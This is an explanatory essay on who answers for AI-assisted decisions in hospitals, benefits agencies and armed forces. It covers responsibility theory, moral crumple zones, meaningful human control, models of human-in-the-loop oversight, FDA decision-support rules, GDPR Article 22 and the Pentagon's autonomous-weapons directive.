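# Who Answers for AI-Assisted Decisions: Designing Human Oversight in Healthcare, Government and the Military

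## Who answers for decisions in hospitals, government agencies and armed forces

Hospitals, government agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to inform decisions that a person formally makes. Engineers call such software decision support. It flags, scores or recommends, and a clinician, official or commander then signs the decision. That person is the overseer, who reviews, approves or can stop what the system proposes. The maker builds and supplies the system, and the using organisation is the hospital, agency or armed force that uses it. The affected person is the one subject to the decision. How these parties divide duties, powers and information largely determines who can prevent an error and who is blamed for it.

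A radiologist reads a chest scan that software has marked as clear, agrees, and sends home a patient with an early tumour. A benefits official refuses a claim because a model scored it as probable fraud, but the family was entitled to the money. A commander approves a strike on a building that a targeting system listed as a weapons store, and the people inside are civilians. In all three examples, the software was wrong and a qualified person went along with it. Whether that person, the software's maker or its buyer should answer for the result depends partly on what "answer for" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different things.

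### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish several meanings of "responsibility". As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his ship. When it sank, he insisted that winter storms were responsible, meaning that they caused the wreck. The courts still held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. Hart listed role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, where capacity means roughly the ability to understand and control what one does. An essay in the collection *Hart on Responsibility* examines this list in detail. For AI-assisted decisions, it helps to split liability into moral and legal liability, and to treat capacity as one requirement for moral blame.

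Role responsibility is the duties that come with a post. The radiologist has it for every scan on her list, whether or not she could have spotted this tumour. Causal responsibility is how far a contribution shaped the outcome. The software contributed little if she would have called the scan clear without it, but if she had a doubt and dropped it when she saw the mark, the software and the people who trained it contributed a good deal.

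Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame fair, requires more than causing an outcome. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) gives the usual conditions: the person can grasp the moral significance of the act, acts freely, and knows enough to be aware of the consequences. Legal responsibility means that a legal system can require payment or impose punishment, and it can arise without moral fault. Some civil liability requires only a fairly simple form of causal control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*), while criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

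People often confuse responsibility with legal liability and then overlook the duties that come before any harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Sattlegger and colleagues start with those duties, borrowing the political philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that a task is an obligation to see to it that something comes about. This means making sure a working process exists, checking on it from time to time, and stepping in when it stops working. So an official whose task is to decide claims correctly needs some means of checking the fraud score. If nobody gave her one, somebody else failed in what Sattlegger and colleagues call a meta-task responsibility, the duty to enable others to do theirs.

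### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is narrower than responsibility. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a superior, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences range from prison to embarrassment on television. They need not follow, but they must be possible, because an actor who faces no such risk is only providing information.

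Much of what organisations call accountability fails this test. A hospital that publishes its software's error rates is being transparent, but publication by itself gives nobody in particular the power to question the hospital. An agency that consults citizens before it launches a model gets useful advice, but the advice concerns conduct that has not happened yet. In a separate article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also sets aside the everyday use of "accountable" as praise for a conscientious official. Software fails the test too, because it can print reasons for its output but cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer consequences for a bad one.

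Bovens's relation does not specify who should answer to the forum. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on moral philosophy to address this in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. A person at fault for a harm almost always belongs among the actors, and a person who suffered it almost always belongs in the forum, directly or through a representative. A company director or a head of procurement may also have to answer because of their position or their ability to pay or explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

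Forums also have a practical difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Several people handle a decision, some later leave their posts, and an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. Bovens describes four ways round this. A forum can hold the organisation to account. It can start with the person at the top and leave superiors to hold their subordinates to account. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which is quick but usually unfair. Or it can judge each person on what they actually contributed. Medicine, government and armed forces have settled on different approaches.

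### What each sector had before AI

In medicine, a licensed professional is responsible for the decision. A regulator (the General Medical Council in Britain, a state medical board in the United States) can restrict or revoke that professional's licence, and disciplinary tribunals, as Bovens notes, try to establish how far the individual physician met professional standards. The hospital is also accountable, as employer and service provider. An injured patient can sue, but in common-law countries generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent practitioner, and thereby caused the injury. The patient with the missed tumour can sue without anyone's permission, though causation will be hard to prove if an earlier diagnosis might not have changed the outcome.

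A benefits official acts under a power that a statute gives to a minister or an agency. British courts have treated the official's decision as the minister's own since the *Carltona* case of 1943. In Britain, a family refused benefits can ask the agency to look again and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own. Higher courts can examine whether the agency acted lawfully, and the minister answers to parliament for the scheme as a whole. Hardly any of these checks apply to the official personally. Bovens describes rank-and-file officials as sheltering behind the minister and answering only to their own superiors. Auditors and ombudsmen can expose bad administration but mostly leave enforcement to others.

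The Dutch childcare benefits scandal strained that structure. A self-learning risk model screened applications, using income and citizenship among its indicators, and its errors set off unfounded fraud investigations. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros over faults as small as a missing signature and, as Sattlegger and colleagues recount, had no means of redress. The government resigned over the affair in 2021, so political accountability did work at the very top, but years late and after the forums that families could have turned to themselves had failed to protect them.

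Commanders get their authority to approve a strike from superiors in the chain of command and answer to them for how they use it. Superiors can reprimand commanders or remove them from their posts, and a court martial can send them to prison. Under the law of war, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. It also makes the state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. But war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a commander who makes a careless mistake about a building will seldom be charged with one, whereas a careless radiologist can lose a negligence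 case. The military can still discipline commanders for negligence.

In broad outline, and with large differences between countries, the three structures compare as follows.

| | Who decides | To whom they answer | What can follow | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A licensed clinician | Professional regulator, employer, civil court | Limits on the licence or its loss, dismissal, damages (which the hospital or an insurer usually pays) | Complain to the hospital or regulator; sue |
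| Government agency | An official using a statutory power | Superiors and the minister, appeal tribunal, courts, auditors; the minister answers to parliament | A new decision, internal discipline, a minister's resignation | Ask for reconsideration, appeal, go to court or an ombudsman |
| Armed force | A commander with authority to approve the strike | Superior officers, military courts, in grave cases an international court; the state answers to other states | Reprimand, loss of command, prison; compensation between states | Report the harm and ask for a payment, which the force can often refuse |

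Immunities and liability rules narrow several of the routes in the table, but the three settings still differ. A patient can start proceedings that may end in a finding against the clinician. A benefit claimant can get the decision changed, but the official who made it will probably never have to answer to a judge. Commanders risk the heaviest personal penalties of the three, but the body that imposes them is usually part of the military, and a bereaved family abroad has no reliable way to make it hear a case.

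AI works within these structures rather than replacing them. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects armed forces to add it to existing systems and rarely deploy it alone, and the same is true of AI that reads scans in a radiology department. But every forum in the table relies on asking the decision-maker for reasons. Sattlegger and colleagues describe an official who depends on a system for the beliefs she acts on, cannot look inside it while it runs, and has no independent grounds for overruling it. If a tribunal asks why she refused a claim, she can only report the system's score.

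### From barriers to design

Philosophers anticipated this problem well before machine learning became widespread. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) described four barriers to accountability that computers create, and Nissenbaum revisited them a quarter of a century later in a paper with Cooper and colleagues.

The first is the problem of many hands, which is worse here than in the ministries Bovens studied. In software companies, no single person is in charge of every choice. Several teams write separate modules, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning involves even more people. One group defines the task, another picks the data, a third trains the model and a fourth monitors it in use. The system may also be built on a pre-trained model from a company that didn't design it for hospitals.

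Nissenbaum's next barrier is the "bug". Programmers talk of bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody is responsible. Statistical software makes this excuse more plausible, because some error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can dismiss any single mistake as part of the expected 6 per cent. If accuracy then drops well below 94 per cent in the clinic, they can call that a bug too, even though the cause may be negligence or patients unlike those in the training data.

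People also blame the computer itself and then stop looking for other explanations. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep their rights over a product but use terms of service, which the buyer accepts with a click, to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

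The standard medical example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* (2022) recounts that the machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had great difficulty reproducing the conditions in which the clinics had seen the faults. If a maker cannot reproduce a fault, it is hard for a clinic to show who was responsible. The US Food and Drug Administration afterwards restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

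Cooper and colleagues think these barriers are avoidable because they come from the way people produce software, sell it and fit it into institutions. They regard tracing harm through a chain of components as a technical challenge that engineers can address. If so, the time to deal with accountability is before the system goes into use.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, turned that thought into advice for civil servants in David Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019). Leslie points out that a statistical model cannot be held morally accountable, and that so many people work on a public-sector project that it may be unclear which of them should be. He therefore recommends answerability and auditability. Answerability means a continuous chain of human responsibility from the first design step to the final outcome,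 with competent people who can justify each result in plain language to non-specialists. Auditability means that builders and users keep records of the data, modelling, testing and running system, so that outsiders can check both the work and the outcome. He calls building both into the whole life of a project "accountability by design", and the part that teams do before launch "anticipatory accountability".

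This was a real advance on publishing principles, but an agency can name someone responsible for every step of a project and still leave that person unable to change anything. Later writers have tried to address this problem. In *Accountability Is A Design Property*, Cockburn (2026) wants responsibility maps to match who can technically change what, and asks whether the human in the loop could competently and reliably have changed the outcome. Cockburn works for the company Synoptix, so this is an industry view, though the one figure he gives reflects poorly on the industry. He cites research in which only 25.6 per cent of the digital health technologies in use in National Health Service organisations had full assurance under the service's own safety standards. A fuller meaning of accountability by design therefore requires that, for each decision, a forum can identify someone, question them,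 and find that they had real influence.

### Blame without control, harm without blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is responsible on paper for an automated system, has little control over it, and takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

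Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The presidential commission found systemic causes but still wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had known about the clogging filters, and the regulators who allowed maintenance to lapse.

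Later cases involve cars and weapons. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Human operators were formally in charge of every launch by the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down allied aircraft in 2003. But they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and their displays were confusing and often incorrect, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. They also lacked training.

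The responsibility gap is the opposite failure. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias began from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. The operating manual for an ordinary machine passes control from maker to user by setting out what the machine will do. The user is responsible if a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can be justly blamed.

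One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers tuned it to avoid missing cancers, which led to more false alarms, and these harm healthy patients. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the program was meant for places with no expert, and anyone who had an expert would not need the program. Hospitals have since had experts check diagnoses in this way. This makes his responsibility gap less likely in radiology than he feared, but it also means that a radiologist could become a crumple zone.

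The step from "nobody could predict this output" to "nobody had control" is also open to dispute. A maker may know how often its system misreads scans even if it cannot predict which ones, and a hospital that buys the system knowing this has made a choice that it can explain to a forum. Many models also stop learning before release. Matthias himself allows that a company might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. The second claim has some merit, since societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But it is easier to accept for Matthias's own example, a Mars rover that falls down a hole, than to defend to the relatives of the people in the building.

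The obvious way to close a gap, where nobody can be blamed for a harm, can create a crumple zone, where someone is blamed for what they could not control. For example, an agency worried that nobody will answer for its fraud model can require an official to approve every refusal. If she has a minute per case and no access to the evidence, she will be blamed for errors she had little chance of catching. Elish similarly writes that systems may take advantage of human operators, even inadvertently, to fill gaps in accountability.

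### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define what would avoid both failures. They call it meaningful human control, a phrase that campaigners and diplomats first used about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's mere presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little, and they set two necessary conditions. Tracking means that the system, including the people in it, responds to the facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and would respond differently if those changed. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background was tracking the wrong thing, however accurate it was. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account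 for its effects. Neither condition requires that person to approve each action at the last moment, so the two philosophers disagree with those who want a human decision before every attack. A system can also meet both conditions and still serve a bad end. The conditions are hard to apply directly because people can disagree about whose reasons matter. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) translates them into four properties for engineers. The most useful to an auditor is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. How well these match depends heavily on whether the overseer can only stop the system, chooses once at the end, or takes part throughout.

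## Choosing the person's part in the decision

Before choosing among those arrangements, a designer has to define the overseer's job. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the overseer is doing it. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price point to more than forty government policies that call for human oversight of algorithms. They found that even policymakers who want a person in the process rarely spell out what that person is supposed to do.

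### Nine purposes

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person may serve, often several at once. Each makes different demands on the designer.

| Purpose | What the person does | What the design has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches errors, adjusts for circumstances, counters bias | Evidence other than the system's output, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | A clear alarm, regular practice, a way to work without the system |
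| Justification | Gives reasons for the decision | Access to the real grounds of the output |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as a person | Contact with them, and freedom to act on what they say |
| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has responded to worries about automation | A visible presence |
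| Friction | Slows the process down | A compulsory pause |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | A post |
| Interface | Links the system to the people who use it | Skill in operating and explaining the system |

Even correction covers three different jobs, and the most familiar is catching plain mistakes. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and then took money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no person involved. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44 per cent error rate is still bad.

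Other corrections depend on knowing the individual. A program that estimates a treatment's risk may assume that blood transfusions are available. A physician whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness should adjust the estimate, but she can only do that if she has talked to the patient. Bias, by contrast, shows up across many cases. An officer who checks one facial-recognition match at a time cannot notice that the software misidentifies Black women more often than white men. Someone who can see many results has to compare them by group.

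Some purposes conflict. An agency may want a person to slow the process down before it accuses a family of fraud, while a hospital needs a person to take over quickly when a system crashes. If officials tailor every decision to the individual, the agency also loses the consistency that was a reason for using software.

Justification is easy to fake. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person may therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the reasons she gives are not the real ones. If she cannot find out why the system scored a claim as it did, her explanation is a rationalisation. Accountability is also easy to fake. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the person responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, but they suspect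 that many overseers today are only stand-ins.

"Humans in the Loop" attributes part of this problem to the MABA-MABA trap, named after an old engineering acronym for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the algorithm, add a human who lacks that weakness, and expect to get the best of both. But automation changes the human's work. A clerk who used to decide claims now watches for rare mistakes in the algorithm's decisions, and people are poor at staying vigilant for long.

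### When a person's input counts

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check whether the overseer has any influence. It borrows from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. In that theory, some programs can pause and get an answer from an outside source, called an oracle. In an AI-assisted decision, the overseer is the outside source and may well be wrong.

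Call the case *x*, and let *f* stand for how the overseer responds to whatever the program presents. A consultation is a "real query" only if different responses would send the program down different paths, and those paths do not all have the same set of possible outputs. An emergency stop does not make a query real, because it ends the process with no output. This gives three set-ups:

- In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. It computes a result *t*(*x*) alone, and the overseer can let the result through or halt the process.
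- In endpoint action, the program prepares some material *r*(*x*), presents it to the overseer once, and adopts the response. The result is *f*(*r*(*x*)).
- In involved interaction, the program makes two or more real queries, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. If the overseer's first response is *a*, the program builds its next prompt from both *x* and *a*, and so on.

For example, a family doctor may have a patient with chronic low back pain who can either continue with exercise and painkillers or see a spine surgeon. Under trivial monitoring, the software reads the record, selects exercise and painkillers, and drafts a letter that the doctor can send or cancel. If she cancels it, the patient has no plan until somebody makes one by hand. Under endpoint action, the software sets out the history, the findings and the evidence for each option, and the doctor's choice becomes the plan.

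With involved interaction, the software first prompts the doctor to record whether the weakness in the patient's leg is new. If it is, the next prompts cover when it began and whether the patient would consider surgery. If it is old, they cover which exercises the patient has tried. The doctor's answers also change which options remain open. An auditor can test a prompt by keeping the record fixed and changing the answer. If the range of possible letters stays the same whatever the doctor enters about the leg, the prompt was not a real question.

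The power to stop matters more than the label "trivial" suggests, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves call it a crucial safety role. Its value depends on what happens if nobody acts. A commander who halts a strike spares the people in the building, at least for now, but a doctor who halts a referral letter leaves a patient in pain without a plan. An official who halts a fraud finding protects the family if payments continue in the meantime, but not if the agency has already suspended them. A veto alone therefore suits decisions where doing nothing is reasonably safe, but not those of an air-defence crew under missile attack.

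A more serious limit is that the test shows only that a person could change the result, not that she does. A doctor who always picks the option at the top of the screen still faces a real query. Chiodo and colleagues admit that a working system is hard to classify, because an auditor has to rule out that the software ignores or even inverts the answers it collects. The mathematics also leaves out human limits. In theory, a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions could become one menu of 2<sup>20</sup> options, a little over a million, which no doctor could use.

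Each set-up has its own weaknesses. People who only monitor get tired, defer to the machine or lack the nerve to halt it. A single choice at the end depends heavily on how well the screen presents the case. Long exchanges wear people down, and many small interactions can give the appearance of influence while barely changing the result. Chiodo and colleagues compiled their list of failures from ethics consultations with start-ups and from earlier research. They did not measure how often each failure occurs, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

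### Does more consultation blur responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction but think it makes responsibility harder to pin down. Every real query reveals something about what the program is doing, so a long exchange breaks one big black box into several smaller ones. But the longer the exchange, the harder it becomes to tell which question or answer led to a bad result. They call this trade-off between explicability and clear responsibility unavoidable.

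The argument for this trade-off between explainability and responsibility is informal. The mathematics classifies programs by how they consult the overseer, but it does not measure explainability or responsibility, so it cannot prove that one must fall as the other rises. Asking the overseer more questions also does not always make a process easier to explain. The questions show what information the program collects, but they may show nothing about how it weighs the answers. A doctor who enters ten findings and gets back "exercise and painkillers" may understand the result no better than one who got it in a single step.

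Responsibility can also remain clear. Suppose the patient has a compressed nerve and should have seen the surgeon weeks earlier. The doctor had entered that the leg weakness was old, although the patient had said it was new. If the hospital has kept the doctor's answers and the exact version of the software, an investigator can rerun the case with that one answer corrected. If the software now recommends the surgeon, the doctor's mistake probably caused the wrong recommendation. If it doesn't, the investigator has to examine the software or the other answers.

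Reruns of long exchanges don't give clear results. If the investigator changes an early answer, the program may produce a question that the doctor never saw, and the investigator has to guess how she would have replied. Two mistakes may each have been enough to cause the harm, so correcting either one alone would not change the outcome. Some software is also partly random and gives different results on the same inputs. Chiodo and colleagues are right about cases like these, but designers have considerable control over how long, adaptive and random an exchange becomes.

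Responsibility is also less clear in the simpler set-ups than it looks. A signature at the end shows who approved the referral and therefore had role responsibility for it. It does not show how far the software's presentation shaped her choice, which is a question of causal responsibility. An official who signs a fraud finding that she could not check is easy to name, and she is the kind of person Elish describes as a moral crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues oppose that kind of scapegoating, so they should not want courts to give much weight to how clearly a signature identifies someone.

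The trade-off is better seen as a tendency that gets stronger as the exchange gets longer. For the back-pain referral, a reasonable compromise is that the doctor responds to a few fixed questions about things she knows that the software has no data on, then makes the choice herself. She can then answer for the findings she entered and for her choice, and the maker can answer for what the software did with the findings.

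### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The overseer's role also helps determine which law applies. In the United States, software that counts as a medical device often needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, which takes time and money. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must display, analyse or print medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

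Under the rule about images, software that reads scans is a device, and the maker cannot avoid that classification by having the radiologist check the software's reading of the chest scan, however carefully she does it.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It did not seek public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The 2022 version had required a list of options and ruled out risk scores (Mondaq, *FDA Loosens The Reins*). The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

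One of the FDA's examples is close to the back-pain referral. Software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, for a clinician to review and act on, gets this lenient treatment. Software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury remains a device, because the patient may need immediate treatment. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to over-rely on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not settled where urgency begins, though its examples count software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device.

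To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software and on what data. The output should also flag missing or unexpected inputs for the individual patient. The exclusion thus gives makers a reason to provide reviewers with this information. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. Crootof and colleagues note that the statute requires only that the designer intend a human to be in the loop. The software would probably not become a device just because the doctors in a clinic accept every recommendation within seconds.

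When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its team worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure it qualified for the exclusion as decision support. A sepsis alarm would probably have trouble qualifying under the current rule on urgent decisions.

For software that already counts as a device, the FDA may move towards a sliding scale. In August it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Under the proposed framework, the FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants software outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside, which would leave the all-or-nothing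 exclusion for decision support unchanged.

### Government decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a benefit. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to, and these come with safeguards. The EU AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be designed for effective oversight.

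Some scholars have read the word "solely" literally, so that a decision falls outside the article if it has even a nominal reviewer. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which Crootof and colleagues quote, token review is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without actually influencing the result does not count. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, trivial monitoring fails this test, while lawyers currently consider endpoint action sufficient to pass it.

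In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions even harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. An applicant whom a bank had turned down wanted to know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that otherwise the agency, which knew how the score worked, would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank could not supply one.

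Chiodo and colleagues describe SCHUFA as a weak endpoint set-up that reverted to trivial monitoring, and they suggest that involved interaction could have avoided a violation of Article 22. This seems optimistic, because the court's test was how heavily the bank relied on the score, and a loan officer can answer a dozen questions and still follow the score every time. The court also left the German judges to decide whether national law authorised the scoring, so it did not itself find a violation. Under the ruling, a benefits office that takes a fraud score from another body cannot rely on its own official's signature to keep that score outside Article 22.

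The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law, and it generally permits solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards. A decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The safeguards require the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

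A British agency therefore needs a nominal reviewer less than before, because it can automate openly. But it can still avoid the safeguards if it persuades a regulator or court that its reviewer played a meaningful part. American agencies have a different reason to add a person. Courts there have struck down purely algorithmic decisions as procedurally unfair, and Crootof and colleagues observe that having a human in the process undermines challenges on that ground.

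### Human judgement without approval of each strike

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and has updated it since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The original text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive permits such weapons but requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

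That phrase does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the type of target and the length of the search, and then let the weapon find its own targets. Those who authorise or operate the weapon must still act with appropriate care and within the law of war, a requirement the 2023 revision kept (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to the version of the announcement on MilitarySpot, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it meets specific exemptions.

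The exemptions depend partly on the operator's role. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous under the directive and does not need the senior review. The directive also exempts certain supervised systems that select targets themselves to defend bases and ships against incoming "time-critical" attacks. The FDA regulates software more strictly when time is short, because the clinician cannot review it, whereas the Pentagon exempts some weapons that exist because there is no time. This exemption is defensible where the target is a missile and waiting would be fatal, but the Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft had that kind of supervisory role.

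The directive covers weapon systems, so it generally doesn't apply to software that only draws up a list of targets, even if an officer approves the entries in seconds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. By early December, about three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rushed update. He asked for details of the safeguards for any change that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions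 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions but keeping their structure.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing them. The principles describe an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because the principles concern future systems and the official was describing current practice. But a person who monitors actions that AI has started may only be able to veto them, and a general promise to keep a human in the loop does not rule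 that out.

### What a nominal reviewer buys

In all three sectors, an organisation can face fewer requirements by giving a person a place in the process. The maker of a referral tool avoids device review, an agency avoids the duties that come with solely automated decisions, and a weapons programme avoids a review by senior officials. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, though it need not be cynical. If a clinician actually examines the basis of each recommendation, an FDA review may add little. Fewer requirements are justified to the extent that the person does the work the regulator would otherwise have to do.

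The regimes demand different evidence of the person's part in the decision. The FDA examines what the software is for and what its maker tells the clinician. The Pentagon classifies a weapon by what it can do after activation and by whether an operator selects its targets. Neither test requires proof that the clinician or operator ever rejects a recommendation. European data protection law comes closest to requiring such proof, because the test after SCHUFA is how strongly the decision draws on the score. A purely nominal review should fail that test, but someone first has to show that it is nominal. A family whose claim an agency has refused sees only its own case, and the agency holds the records that would show how often officials depart from the score.

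## Dividing design duties between the maker and the organisation that uses the system

How often an overseer should reject the software's output depends on how often that output is wrong, and someone determines much of that error rate before she sees any cases. Most screening systems compute a score for each case and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms.

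### What the alarm threshold decides

Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1 per cent) are truly positive, whether they are tumours, fraudulent claims or weapons stores. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 that the system flags, and specificity is the share of the other 9,900 that it does not flag. The same model might perform like this at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
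|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 41% |

Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the two thresholds. The system is right in about 95 per cent of cases at the lower threshold and 98.7 per cent at the higher one, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99 per cent.

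The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one removes 396 false alarms and adds 20 misses. If a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the lower threshold does less harm in total when

10*M* + 495*F* < 30*M* + 99*F*

which simplifies to *M* > 19.8*F*. Anyone who picks the lower threshold is treating one miss as at least as bad as about twenty false alarms, whether or not they have thought of it that way.

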